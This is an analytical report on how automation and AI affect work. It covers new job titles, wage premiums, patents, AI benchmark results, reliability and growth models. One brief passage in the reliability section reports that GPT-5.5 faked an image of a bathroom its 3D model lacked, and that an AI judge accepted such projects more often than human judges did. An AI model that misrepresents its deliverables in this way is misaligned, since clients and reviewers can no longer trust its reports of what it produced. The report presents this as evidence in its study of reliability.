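Nearly one in five workers in new job titles is a large share, but about four in five still had titles that existed in 1970. Much of the recovery in demand for labor after automation must have come from growth in old occupations and from new tasks within them that a list of titles would not show.

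### What new work pays and who gets it

People with new job titles earned about a sixth more than other workers in 2011–2023, mostly because new titles cluster in well-paid occupations. Among workers in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, with similar education, age, sex and race, the premium was 1.8%. It was 3.8% for titles that arose from new technology, such as "database administrator", and 1.0% for other new titles, such as "conference planner". In 1950, these two premiums were 2.2% and 0.6%.

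The premium was much larger for recent titles than for older ones:

| Period when the title entered the index | Technology-linked | Other new work | All new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 1980–2000 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1970–1980 | 0.2 | −1.3 | −0.8 |

*Wage premium in 2011–2023 over jobs that existed by 1970, in log points, which are close to percentages.*

The economists attribute the premium to scarcity. A new job calls for expertise that few people have yet, and the extra pay disappears as others learn it. MIT's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of the research, describes the technology premium as more persistent. The technology premium is higher in every row, but it has almost vanished for job titles from the 1970s.

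Scarcity is a plausible explanation for these numbers, but not the only one. All the wages come from the same years, so the older titles may never have paid much, though this is less likely because both kinds of new work show the same decline. The premium could also shrink because demand for an aging skill falls or because more people acquire it. Or the premium may reflect ability, if more able workers are the ones who move into new jobs. Records that follow 1.8 million people from 1940 to 1950 help a little with this last problem. People who did new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar workers, whether or not they were still doing new work. After adjusting for 1940 earnings, the gap is 0.7%, which could be chance.

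New work goes disproportionately to the educated and, to a lesser degree, the young. In 2011–2023, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to have new job titles than similar workers who had stopped at high school. Workers aged 55 to 64 were 0.8 points less likely to have them than those under 30.

New work for people without a degree has also shifted from factories and offices toward health and personal services, which typically pay less. Factory and office jobs, which are in the middle of the pay scale, made up more than 40% of the new work done by people with less than four years of college in the middle of the twentieth century. Today they make up less than a quarter.

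So the workers who lose tasks to machines may gain little from the new tasks that technology creates. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports Autor's remark that if a million jobs disappear and a million appear, the people who take the new jobs are usually not the people who lost the old ones. Many older telephone operators had this experience after dial exchanges arrived.

### Which inventions create new work

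*New Frontiers* also tests where new job titles come from. It distinguishes inventions that augment an occupation from inventions that automate it. The first kind improves or extends what the occupation produces, and the second does tasks its workers used to do. One invention can do both.

To tell augmenting patents from automating ones, Autor and colleagues matched American patents from 1920 to 2018 to occupations by their wording, as Schmidt and colleagues did, but with two descriptions of each occupation instead of one. The census titles represent what the occupation produces, and a Labor Department dictionary describes the tasks its workers perform. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting because it resembles the title "technician, fingernail", while a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automating because it resembles the tasks of mail handlers.

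Occupations with many augmenting patents also tend to have many automating patents. When the analysis includes both, an occupation with 10% more augmenting patents gained about 2% more new job titles over a decade, while automating patents did not clearly predict new titles.

Growing demand for an occupation could produce both patents and new titles, which would make the link misleading. The team therefore looked at breakthrough patents, which differed sharply from earlier patents and resembled many later ones. Patenting in a field rises about twenty years after a breakthrough, and that rise is unlikely to be a response to demand for one occupation. The results still held with this method, and 10% more augmenting patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more automating patents lowered it by about 0.42%.

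The balance between creating and displacing work seems to have worsened. Before 1980, 10% more augmenting patents led to about 2.6% more new job titles in a decade, compared with only 1.4% after 1980. Automating patents also appear to have cut employment more after 1980, but the earlier estimate is too imprecise for a firm comparison. These results agree with Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 finding, from quite different data, that reinstatement weakened after 1987. Autor and colleagues consider their measures too new to settle the matter.

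The gains and losses often fall on different people, even when they come from one invention. For example, a patented system for securing data augments the work of computer scientists but automates some of the work of office machine operators. History therefore gives no reason to expect that automating a job will itself create new work for the people who did it.

### What the census index leaves out

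New job titles are an imperfect measure of new tasks. Nurses have taken on a great many new tasks since 1970, but these don't count as new work unless they produce a new specialty. A new title can also describe work people already did. Manicurists existed long before "technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000. And because the bureau rarely removes titles, the index records almost none of the jobs that have disappeared.

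New work can take decades to enter the census index of occupations. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as inventor of aeroplanes in the next, but "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950. The index's growth also depends on how much effort the Census Bureau puts into updating it, and the bureau added very few titles in the 1990 and 2010 editions.

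The latest edition the researchers used dates from 2018, so their counts contain no job titles that emerged with ChatGPT or later. A prompt engineer who answered the survey in 2023 would appear under an older title or be counted as doing old work. Studies of AI's effect on jobs have much the same limitation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* points out that they cover existing occupations, for which there are data, and could miss both new occupations and new work within old ones.

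Other methods may be quicker. Naked Capitalism's *The Geography and Determinants of ‘New Work’ in the United States* (2024) describes one that uses software to compare the meanings of job titles, so that mere rewording counts for less, but it still depends on titles. Yicai Global's *China's Labor Market in AI Era*, an account of a report on Chinese jobs, recommends tracking the duties and requirements in job advertisements instead, because titles change long after the work does.

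The index lists only jobs that people hold, which is its most serious limitation for predicting the effects of AI. When a new task goes to a machine from the start, no worker reports it on a census form. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they have no way to measure them. The count of new work therefore doesn't show what share of all new tasks went to people, which would be the most useful number for extrapolating to AI.

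### Would AI do the new tasks?

New work raises demand for labor only while people do it better or more cheaply than machines. Some economists have long doubted that people can keep this advantage. Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced, and Daniel Susskind wrote in 2020 that people would have to retreat to "an ever-shrinking set of activities". Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) quote both in an early presentation of *New Frontiers*, as the view they would test with their data.

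So far, the variety of paid work has grown, and labor's share of income has both risen and fallen over the decades. This would be hard to explain if machines only took tasks away. But people got the new work because earlier machines could not learn. Someone had to notice that a new task was common enough to be worth automating, then design and build a machine for it, and in the meantime people did the work.

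New work often lasted a long time before it was automated. Between 1940 and 1980, typists, secretaries and office machine operators were among the occupations that gained the most workers and new titles. After 1980, typists and secretaries gained few titles and declined as computers spread. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* quotes Autor on the general pattern, in which expertise becomes common knowledge and then "itself gets automated".

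A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that interval. Suppose that a steady number of new tasks, $r$, goes to people each year, and that people keep each task for $T$ years on average before machines take it over. The number of new tasks in human hands at any time is then

$$N = r \times T$$

If 100 new tasks appear each year and the interval is 40 years, people have 4,000 of them. If AI shortens the interval to two years, people have only 200, even though new tasks appear as fast as before. To get back to 4,000, the economy would have to produce 2,000 new tasks a year, twenty times as many. If AI can do the new tasks from the first day, $r$ is zero and the rate of invention no longer matters to workers.

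A short interval would also discourage people from learning new work. If machines take over a task two years after someone starts a year of training for it, that person has one year to earn back the cost of the training. In the wage figures above, jobs with technology-linked titles still paid a premium of about 4% two to four decades after the titles entered the index, so people who trained for them had plenty of time to do so.

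This argument assumes that AI will learn new tasks about as readily as people do. The history of job titles can't show whether AI will have that capability. Korinek and Leicht make the same assumption when they doubt that displaced workers will have other jobs to move into. Several replies accept it at least in part, and some are stronger than others.

#### Scarce expertise

Autor's account of new work starts from expertise. MIT quotes him as saying, "If everyone is an expert, then no one is an expert." A job pays well when it needs specialized knowledge that few people have. New fields keep creating such knowledge, and at first little of it is written down for an AI system to learn from, so the people who work out how to do the job are ahead of any machine for a time.

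This is a good argument for expecting some interval, but a weak one for expecting a long interval. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, and it spreads slowly among people because each of them has to train. Once a single AI system has learned the task, its owner can run as many copies as there is compute for, and the scarcity ends. Autor does not claim otherwise. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI extends people's expertise or turns it into a commodity.

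#### New demand

Much new work does not come from technology. About two-thirds of the 18.3% of workers in new job titles held titles that the researchers did not link to technology. People want new things as they get richer or older. Autor and colleagues found that occupations gained new titles faster when an aging population raised demand for what they produce, and more slowly when Chinese imports reduced that demand.

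Government demand has also created new work. During the Second World War, the United States paid for large factories in some counties and not in others. Autor and colleagues report that by 1950, the share of workers in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with these factories than in comparable counties without them, though there had been no difference in 1940. Between 85% and 90% of the extra new work was linked to technology.

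People will surely keep wanting new things, whatever machines can do, but demand determines only what the economy makes, not whether people do the work. In 1943 a new aircraft factory had to hire people because there was no other way to build aircraft. If machines could run the factory, the same spending would create new tasks but hardly any new work for people. The argument that new demand will create jobs is strongest where customers specifically want a person, as they may with a drama therapist, but in those cases it no longer depends on the work being new.

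The patent evidence has the same problem. An invention counts as augmenting if its patent text resembles descriptions of what an occupation produces. In the past, improving the product raised demand for the people who made it. But a future patent for a new kind of legal service would count as augmenting even if software provided the whole service, so the historical link between such patents and employment could break.

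#### Supervision

Someone has to tell AI systems what to do and check what they have done. This is new work that AI itself creates, and it grows as firms use more AI. The number of supervisors needed is

supervisors = amount of AI work ÷ amount that one person can oversee

If firms use ten times as much AI and each person can oversee twice as much of it, the number of supervisors rises fivefold. If each person can oversee twenty times as much, the number halves. More reliable systems need less checking, so AI use and the amount each person can oversee will probably both rise, but nobody knows which will rise faster. Machines can also learn to supervise, and every correction a supervisor makes is a possible training example. Supervision is a convincing source of work as long as AI makes mistakes that people can catch and other AI systems can't.

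#### Incentives

The theoretical model in *New Frontiers* suggests another reason new work might go to people. When demand grows in a field where machines are scarce and expensive, entrepreneurs have a reason to invent work that uses people instead. The supply of new human tasks therefore depends partly on prices, and cheap labor would increase it. This would keep people employed, but it depends on wages being low relative to the cost of machines. If compute keeps getting cheaper, wages would have to keep falling to maintain the incentive.

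None of the four replies shows that people would keep most new tasks if AI could learn them quickly. Together they make it likely that people would get some of the new work for a while. The remaining question is how long, which is $T$ in the formula.

### The jobs AI has created so far

The largest published count comes from LinkedIn, the professional networking site. In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, its chief operating officer, Shapero, reports that the world economy gained 1.3 million AI-related jobs in two years. They include AI engineers, data annotators and "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside a customer's business to get an AI product running there. LinkedIn also counts more than 600,000 new jobs in data centers.

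About 160 million people work in the United States. If 18.3% of them are in job titles introduced since 1970, employment in new titles grew by an average of about 600,000 a year over roughly five decades. LinkedIn's 1.3 million averages 650,000 a year worldwide. That is a respectable start for AI, which is young and only one technology among many, but it is far too small to offset large job losses if they came.

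The count does not subtract jobs that AI has eliminated, and Shapero gives no breakdown by role and no figures on pay or how long the jobs last. A company that sells recruitment services also has some interest in a hopeful number. The data center jobs could be especially hard to interpret because construction jobs end when the building is finished, while operating it takes fewer people for longer.

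New tasks are also appearing inside existing jobs, where LinkedIn's count and the census would miss them. The number of American roles that require AI literacy rose by 70% in a year, according to Shapero. *Enhance or Eliminate?*, from a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics newsletter, summarizes research on American job advertisements. In occupations prone to automation, employers listed 7% fewer of the skills they had previously requested, and fewer new skills appeared. In occupations that AI was more likely to augment, employers asked for more AI skills, such as writing prompts. *New Frontiers* found the same pattern for earlier inventions, but the job-advertisement research covers only the first few years of generative AI, and a skill listed in an advertisement may represent only a minor task.

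How long these jobs last depends on the work they involve. Businesses need forward-deployed engineers because AI products are hard to fit into their operations, so demand will shrink if the products become easy to install or can install themselves. AI engineers are better placed while the technology keeps changing, but much of their work is programming, which AI also does.

Data annotation looks the least durable. Annotators label images or grade a model's answers so that models can learn to do the same thing. Once a model reliably labels one kind of example, developers have little reason to keep paying people to label it. Annotators then have work only if developers want to teach models something harder, which may require a doctor or a lawyer instead of the person who labeled the images. Total spending on annotation could grow for years even if each task lasted only months.

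Some new jobs have been short-lived, such as "chat room host", one of the titles Lin found in the 2000 census index. It would be a change, though, for most new jobs to be short-lived. Mentions of once-new job titles in English-language books have typically fallen by only 20% to 50% in the three to five decades after the titles entered the index, so most new work has outlasted the careers of the first people to do it.

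## Why might AI differ from every earlier technology?

In the past, people got most of the new work because each machine could do only a few tasks, and building a machine for new tasks took years. AI might break this pattern if one technology can do most tasks and learn new ones quickly. Economists had a similar worry decades before current AI existed, and they expressed it most famously by comparing workers to horses.

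### Horses and task encroachment

Wassily Leontief made the comparison in 1983, when he predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production.

The growth in the number of American horses before 1900 was a poor guide to what came next. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways spread. Trains took over long journeys, but horses still had to haul goods and passengers to and from the stations. Cars, trucks and tractors then took over the short journeys and the farm work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

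Unlike horses, people own shares, houses and pensions, so some of the income from machines goes to them, though many people own very little. People also vote, so they can make governments tax the owners of machines or protect jobs, and they are the customers for whatever the machines produce. These differences matter a great deal for whether people would be poor, but less for whether they would have work, because owning shares in an unstaffed factory provides a dividend but not a job.

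People can also stay in demand by learning new trades. Once engines could pull and carry more cheaply, there was no other work to train horses for, but the children of farm workers could become typists. The comparison with horses fails as long as there are enough trades that people can learn and machines can't do more cheaply.

Daniel Susskind's *A World Without Work* (2020) describes a more gradual process, which he calls task encroachment. Machines take on more and more tasks that require physical, mental or emotional skills, often using different methods from people. Susskind expects some tasks to remain for people but worries that they may not provide enough work for everyone who wants it. But encroachment could reach a limit, so the argument for near-total replacement needs reasons specific to AI.

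### The case for a break

Those reasons can be written as six premises:

1. One AI system can do many kinds of task.
2. AI can learn a new task faster than people can retrain for it.
3. Once one system has a skill, its owner can copy it at low cost.
4. The cost of doing a given task with AI keeps falling.
5. AI can help to invent its own successors.
6. Robots can extend AI to physical work.

Near-total replacement doesn't require all six differences. If AI could eventually do almost every task, including physical ones, for less than people charge, it would replace nearly all labor even if it learned slowly and never improved itself. Fast learning would shorten the time before AI took over new tasks from people. Copying and self-improvement mainly affect how quickly replacement happens.

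*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) summarizes Dario Amodei's argument that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people clear roles, such as loading and operating the machines. He argues that AI has improved over a few years and threatens junior workers in many fields at once, so displaced workers may find few openings in the places they would normally look.

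### How many kinds of task can one system do?

Earlier software could do a task only if a programmer could write down the rules for it. This protected a lot of work from automation, because people can do many things they can't fully explain. Current AI models learn from examples instead, and a single model can draft a contract, write software and plan a lesson.

OpenAI's GDPval is the best-known test of this breadth. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person seven hours on average. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which they rate the model's work as good or better. The best score was about 12% in 2024, for GPT-4o, according to Towards AI's *TAI #183*. By April 2026 it was 84.9%, for GPT-5.5, according to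 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on whole projects instead. It consists of 240 jobs that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D product models. The jobs took the freelancers a mean of 29 hours and cost a mean of $633. Human reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

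OpenAI's models have made very different progress on the two tests:

| Model | Released | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the work being tested. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the freelance projects involve a lot of video, audio and 3D design, which models do less well. The freelance projects also require a complete set of files that work together. Scale Labs found that 46% of the early failures were of amateurish quality and 36% had missing or unfinished pieces.

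The highest published score on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, up from 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025. But the later models also had more help, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. The rise therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved, although an employer could give them the same help.

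Newer models do even better at GDPval's tasks, but the latest ranking compares them with each other instead of with people. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rated Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 points and Opus 5, released two months before it, at 1,730. On the benchmark's chess-style scale, that gap means Opus 5.5's work should win about 69% of direct comparisons with Opus 5's.

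The benchmark Agents' Last Exam covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, from insurance to brain imaging, and is graded automatically. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model in November, completed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

These results strongly support the claim that one system can do many kinds of computer work, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the economy. GDPval covers occupations whose work is largely digital, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work and anything that requires dealing directly with a client, such as tutoring.

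### How long can AI work alone?

A common objection used to be that AI could manage short exercises but lost its way in long ones. METR, the evaluation organization, measures this with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

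$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $H$, the chance is 50%, so $H$ is the time horizon. It measures the length of the task for a person, not how long the AI runs.

In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20 (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). The margin was wide because METR had few long tasks. Even in the larger set it introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer.

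In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from a work week to a work year in about 20 months.

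There are good reasons not to rely on that projection. A 50% chance of success is too low for most employers, and at an 80% success rate, METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at only 27 minutes. Each doubling also may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer ones get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

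Outside software, the time a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety found that models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Length is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, but a work-week horizon in software doesn't mean that AI can do a week of any office job.

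### Learning and copying skills

Developers can train a model on a task, which changes the model permanently, or users can give it instructions and examples, which it can apply at once but doesn't retain by itself.

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning on the spot by putting a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. In April 2026, Tawil cited the test as evidence that AI's success at coding might be an aberration. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9%, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI had changed two settings to match real-world use more closely, and says the changes do not specifically target this test. Even so, the result greatly weakens the objection that AI can only repeat patterns from its training.

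A game with clear rules is still much simpler than a new occupation. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, whom Tawil cites, argues that AI can't replace many workers until it learns continuously from experience, as a new employee does from each correction. OpenAI has introduced a partial substitute, an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work during long coding projects. This helps with remembering facts, but it is less clear that notes can build skill the way practice does for people.

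Retraining takes people months or years, which gives AI plenty of time to learn the same skills, even if it learns only when developers release a new model. If METR's trend continued, models would be able to complete tasks about 100 times as long as they can now by the time someone starting a two-year software course today finished it. The trend may well slow down, but uncertainty about it makes it harder to choose what to study.

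A trained model is a file, so its owner can run as many copies as the available compute allows. Generative AI has also spread quickly, reaching about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That figure includes even light users and doesn't measure how much work firms have handed over to AI. Copies also share faults, so if one misreads a clause, all of them may, whereas a hundred people would probably make different mistakes.

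### Is AI work cheap?

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that models did tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts (The Decoder, *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*). The cost estimate includes only the charge for running the model, not the cost of checking, correcting and using its output.

Failures also raise the cost of each acceptable project. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each project on the Remote Labor Index and succeeded at 15.8% of them. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with a mean of $633 for the freelancers. Most projects finished below the limit, so the true cost was lower, but the client would have had to review about six projects to find each good one. Raising the success rate to 50% would cut the $950 figure to $300 with no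 change in the budget or the price of computing.

Newer models can also be quicker at the same work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But the price of the best model doesn't always fall. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 three times the budget of the other models because that model costs more per unit of text.

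### Can AI invent its successors?

No earlier technology did much of the work of improving itself. Tractors, for example, did not design better tractors. If AI could do that work, its remaining weaknesses, including those skeptics consider fundamental, might not last long.

AI already does part of the work of building AI. Models write programs called kernels, which control how an AI chip carries out calculations, and better kernels make training and running AI cheaper. Import AI (2026) describes tests of this skill as a meaningful sign of how well AI can build itself. Writing kernels suits AI because a computer can immediately check whether a new kernel is correct and faster.

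Choosing a research direction is harder to automate, because success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. In November 2026, METR included some open-ended work of this kind in its tests by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

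Evidence from inside a leading laboratory is more favorable to the premise. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on a set of benchmarks has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably drove much of the speedup but has no decisive evidence. More computing power or more researchers could also have contributed.

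These findings are compatible because AI can make researchers much more productive by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the important ideas. This partial automation of AI research is consistent with OpenAI's judgment in July, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. But faster research means that later models arrive sooner, including ones that may be able to supply the ideas.

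### Robots and physical work

Near-total replacement also requires machines that can do physical work. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. AI without a body could do many tasks in the other 63%, such as a nurse's paperwork, but not physical tasks such as lifting patients.

The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a narrow set of movements in a space arranged for them, so they resemble earlier automation. Humanoid robots that use AI are meant to switch between tasks, and a few have done paid work. The company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. That month, Agility Robotics reported that its robots had moved more than 100,000 containers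 at a warehouse in Georgia.

These were real jobs, but each robot did essentially one task in one place. This shows a humanoid robot can be useful, but doesn't show it can switch between tasks as a warehouse worker does. The companies chose which results to publish, but robots have had a year to improve since then.

Robots are behind language models for reasons that may not last. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but no similar record exists of how much force to use when turning a stiff tap. Developers have to collect such data, and a photograph in Tawil's paper shows humanoid robots in Shaoxing, China, following technicians to learn job skills. Robots' mistakes are also harder to undo than those of language models. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to become reliable, but they now carry paying passengers in several American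 cities.

Physical skills are also slower to copy, because each copy needs a robot body. Firms installed about 542,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024. At that rate, building 100 million would take about 185 years, or about eight if production doubled every year. So even after a sudden breakthrough in robot skill, people would still do much of the physical work for some years while factories built enough robots.

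If robots could do physical work, cost might not delay their use for long. A $100,000 robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $5 an hour, before power, repairs and supervision. The need for physical work is therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI will replace human labor in the next few years, but a much weaker objection to the idea that it eventually will.

### Why good scores on tasks don't add up to a job

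A job includes deciding which tasks need doing, finding the information for them, and dealing with the consequences when something goes wrong. Most benchmarks remove these parts by giving the model a clear request and all the files it needs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even very high scores would show that people could hand over more of the execution to AI, and would then spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

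Errors also accumulate. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and AI gets each one right with the same independent probability:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting the whole project right |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.4% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 97% | 74% |

A model that is right 83% of the time on separate tasks would therefore fail at most projects. Agents' Last Exam shows a milder version of this gap. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% with partial credit but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks.

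The same arithmetic is why small improvements deserve attention. Each row of the table adds 14 percentage points to the chance of getting a part right, but the first step raises the success rate on whole projects by about 13 points and the next by 58. The first two rows happen to match the rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8%. Real projects don't fit this arithmetic exactly, because their parts are not independent and some are much harder than others. Still, Scale Labs saw steady improvement in direct comparisons between models, which the rate of finished projects would not have shown because almost none of the models' work was good enough to accept.

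#### Reliability

Skeptics' most practical objection is that AI can't be trusted to work unchecked. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes. If the AI fails half the time and the person has to redo the task when it does, the average human time is 45 minutes. That average falls to 21 minutes at a 10% failure rate and to just under 16 at 1%. Further improvement saves almost nothing as long as someone checks everything.

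An employer has reason to stop checking only when

failure rate × cost of an undetected failure < cost of checking

If an AI fails at a task 1% of the time, checking its work isn't worthwhile when an undetected failure would cost less than 100 times as much as a check. That would be true of a misplaced comma in an internal memo but not of a wrong drug dose. Human labor on a task can therefore fall gradually to the time needed for checking, then drop suddenly to almost nothing once checking is no longer worthwhile.

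Tawil reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found only modest gains in reliability over nearly two years in which capability improved rapidly. Newer models have improved on some measures. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2% on the company's internal test of false statements, where lower is better, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate of 4.2% would still be far too high for much legal or medical work.

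AI could also check the work, but it isn't yet good at checking complex projects. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this. The reliability objection is weaker than it was a year ago, but it still applies to most work where mistakes are expensive.

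#### Context and tacit knowledge

Employees know which client dislikes surprises and which spreadsheet is out of date. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down, so a model can't read it.

Scores are lower on tests that require models to search through scattered or incomplete information. In November 2026, the top scores on Snorkel AI's leaderboards were 30.5% for insurance underwriting and 27.8% for manufacturing decisions. The leaderboards show no human scores, and developers often design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so these results don't establish how far AI is behind people. But they suggest that AI has made less progress on the problem of context than on long tasks.

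Models also struggle with the related skill of judgment. They failed to design useful evaluations for METR and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the best previous bound of 240. A lack of originality can't explain both the poor judgment and the proof.

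Feedback is a better explanation. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and they can generate millions of attempts when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof. It may take years to find out whether a hiring decision or a research direction was a good one, which could protect work that depends on judgment for some time. The delay also gives developers a reason to record how experienced people make such decisions and what happens afterwards. Those records will become easier to collect as more office work passes through AI systems.

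## How would economic growth respond as machines take over more tasks?

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all spread in that time without changing the long-run rate. AI might be the first technology to raise it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks this is quite possible but expects the rise to be slow, because output also depends on the tasks that machines still do badly. Other economists' forecasts range from an unnoticeable gain to explosive growth within a few years.

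### Estimates for the next ten years

As long as AI cuts costs on only a modest share of work, economists can estimate its effect by multiplying four numbers. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital doesn't explain. It rises by about

labor's share of income × share of labor's tasks that AI affects × how much of that work uses AI × average saving

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work through an example for 2030. Labor earns 60% of income, AI affects 30% of tasks, and firms use it for 40% of the work in those tasks. Each use cuts costs by about 36%, or 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying these together (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45) gives a gain of about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, mostly because firms also build more machines.

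Acemoglu used this method in 2024 and estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and got 0.7 points, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). Over ten years, the first estimate implies a gain of less than 1% and the second a gain of about 7%. The two sides need not disagree much about any single number, because raising three of the four factors by about 90% each would turn 0.1 into 0.7.

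*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes how Acemoglu based his 2024 estimate on evidence about which tasks AI could affect and how much it saved on them. Models' scores on GDPval's office tasks have risen steeply since 2024, which suggests that this evidence has quickly become outdated. AI may still have only a small effect on growth over ten years if firms adopt it slowly, but the 2024 estimate is weak evidence for that outcome.

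The multiplication also works only for small changes. Once AI makes a large part of the economy's work very cheap, the result depends on whether cheap tasks can substitute for expensive ones.

### Why scarce tasks limit output

A faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, although most of its other parts worked. Economists call a task that can hold back everything else in this way a weak link. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti describe an economy full of weak links with the formula

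$$Y=\left(\sum_i \alpha_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that the economy performs, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that task, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. In an earlier model that Jones developed with two other economists, machines and people never got better at a given task. Jones and Tonetti let both improve, at different rates.

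The formula is easiest to follow when $\sigma$ is 0.5. With two tasks of equal weight, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{Y}=\frac{0.5}{Y_1}+\frac{0.5}{Y_2}$$

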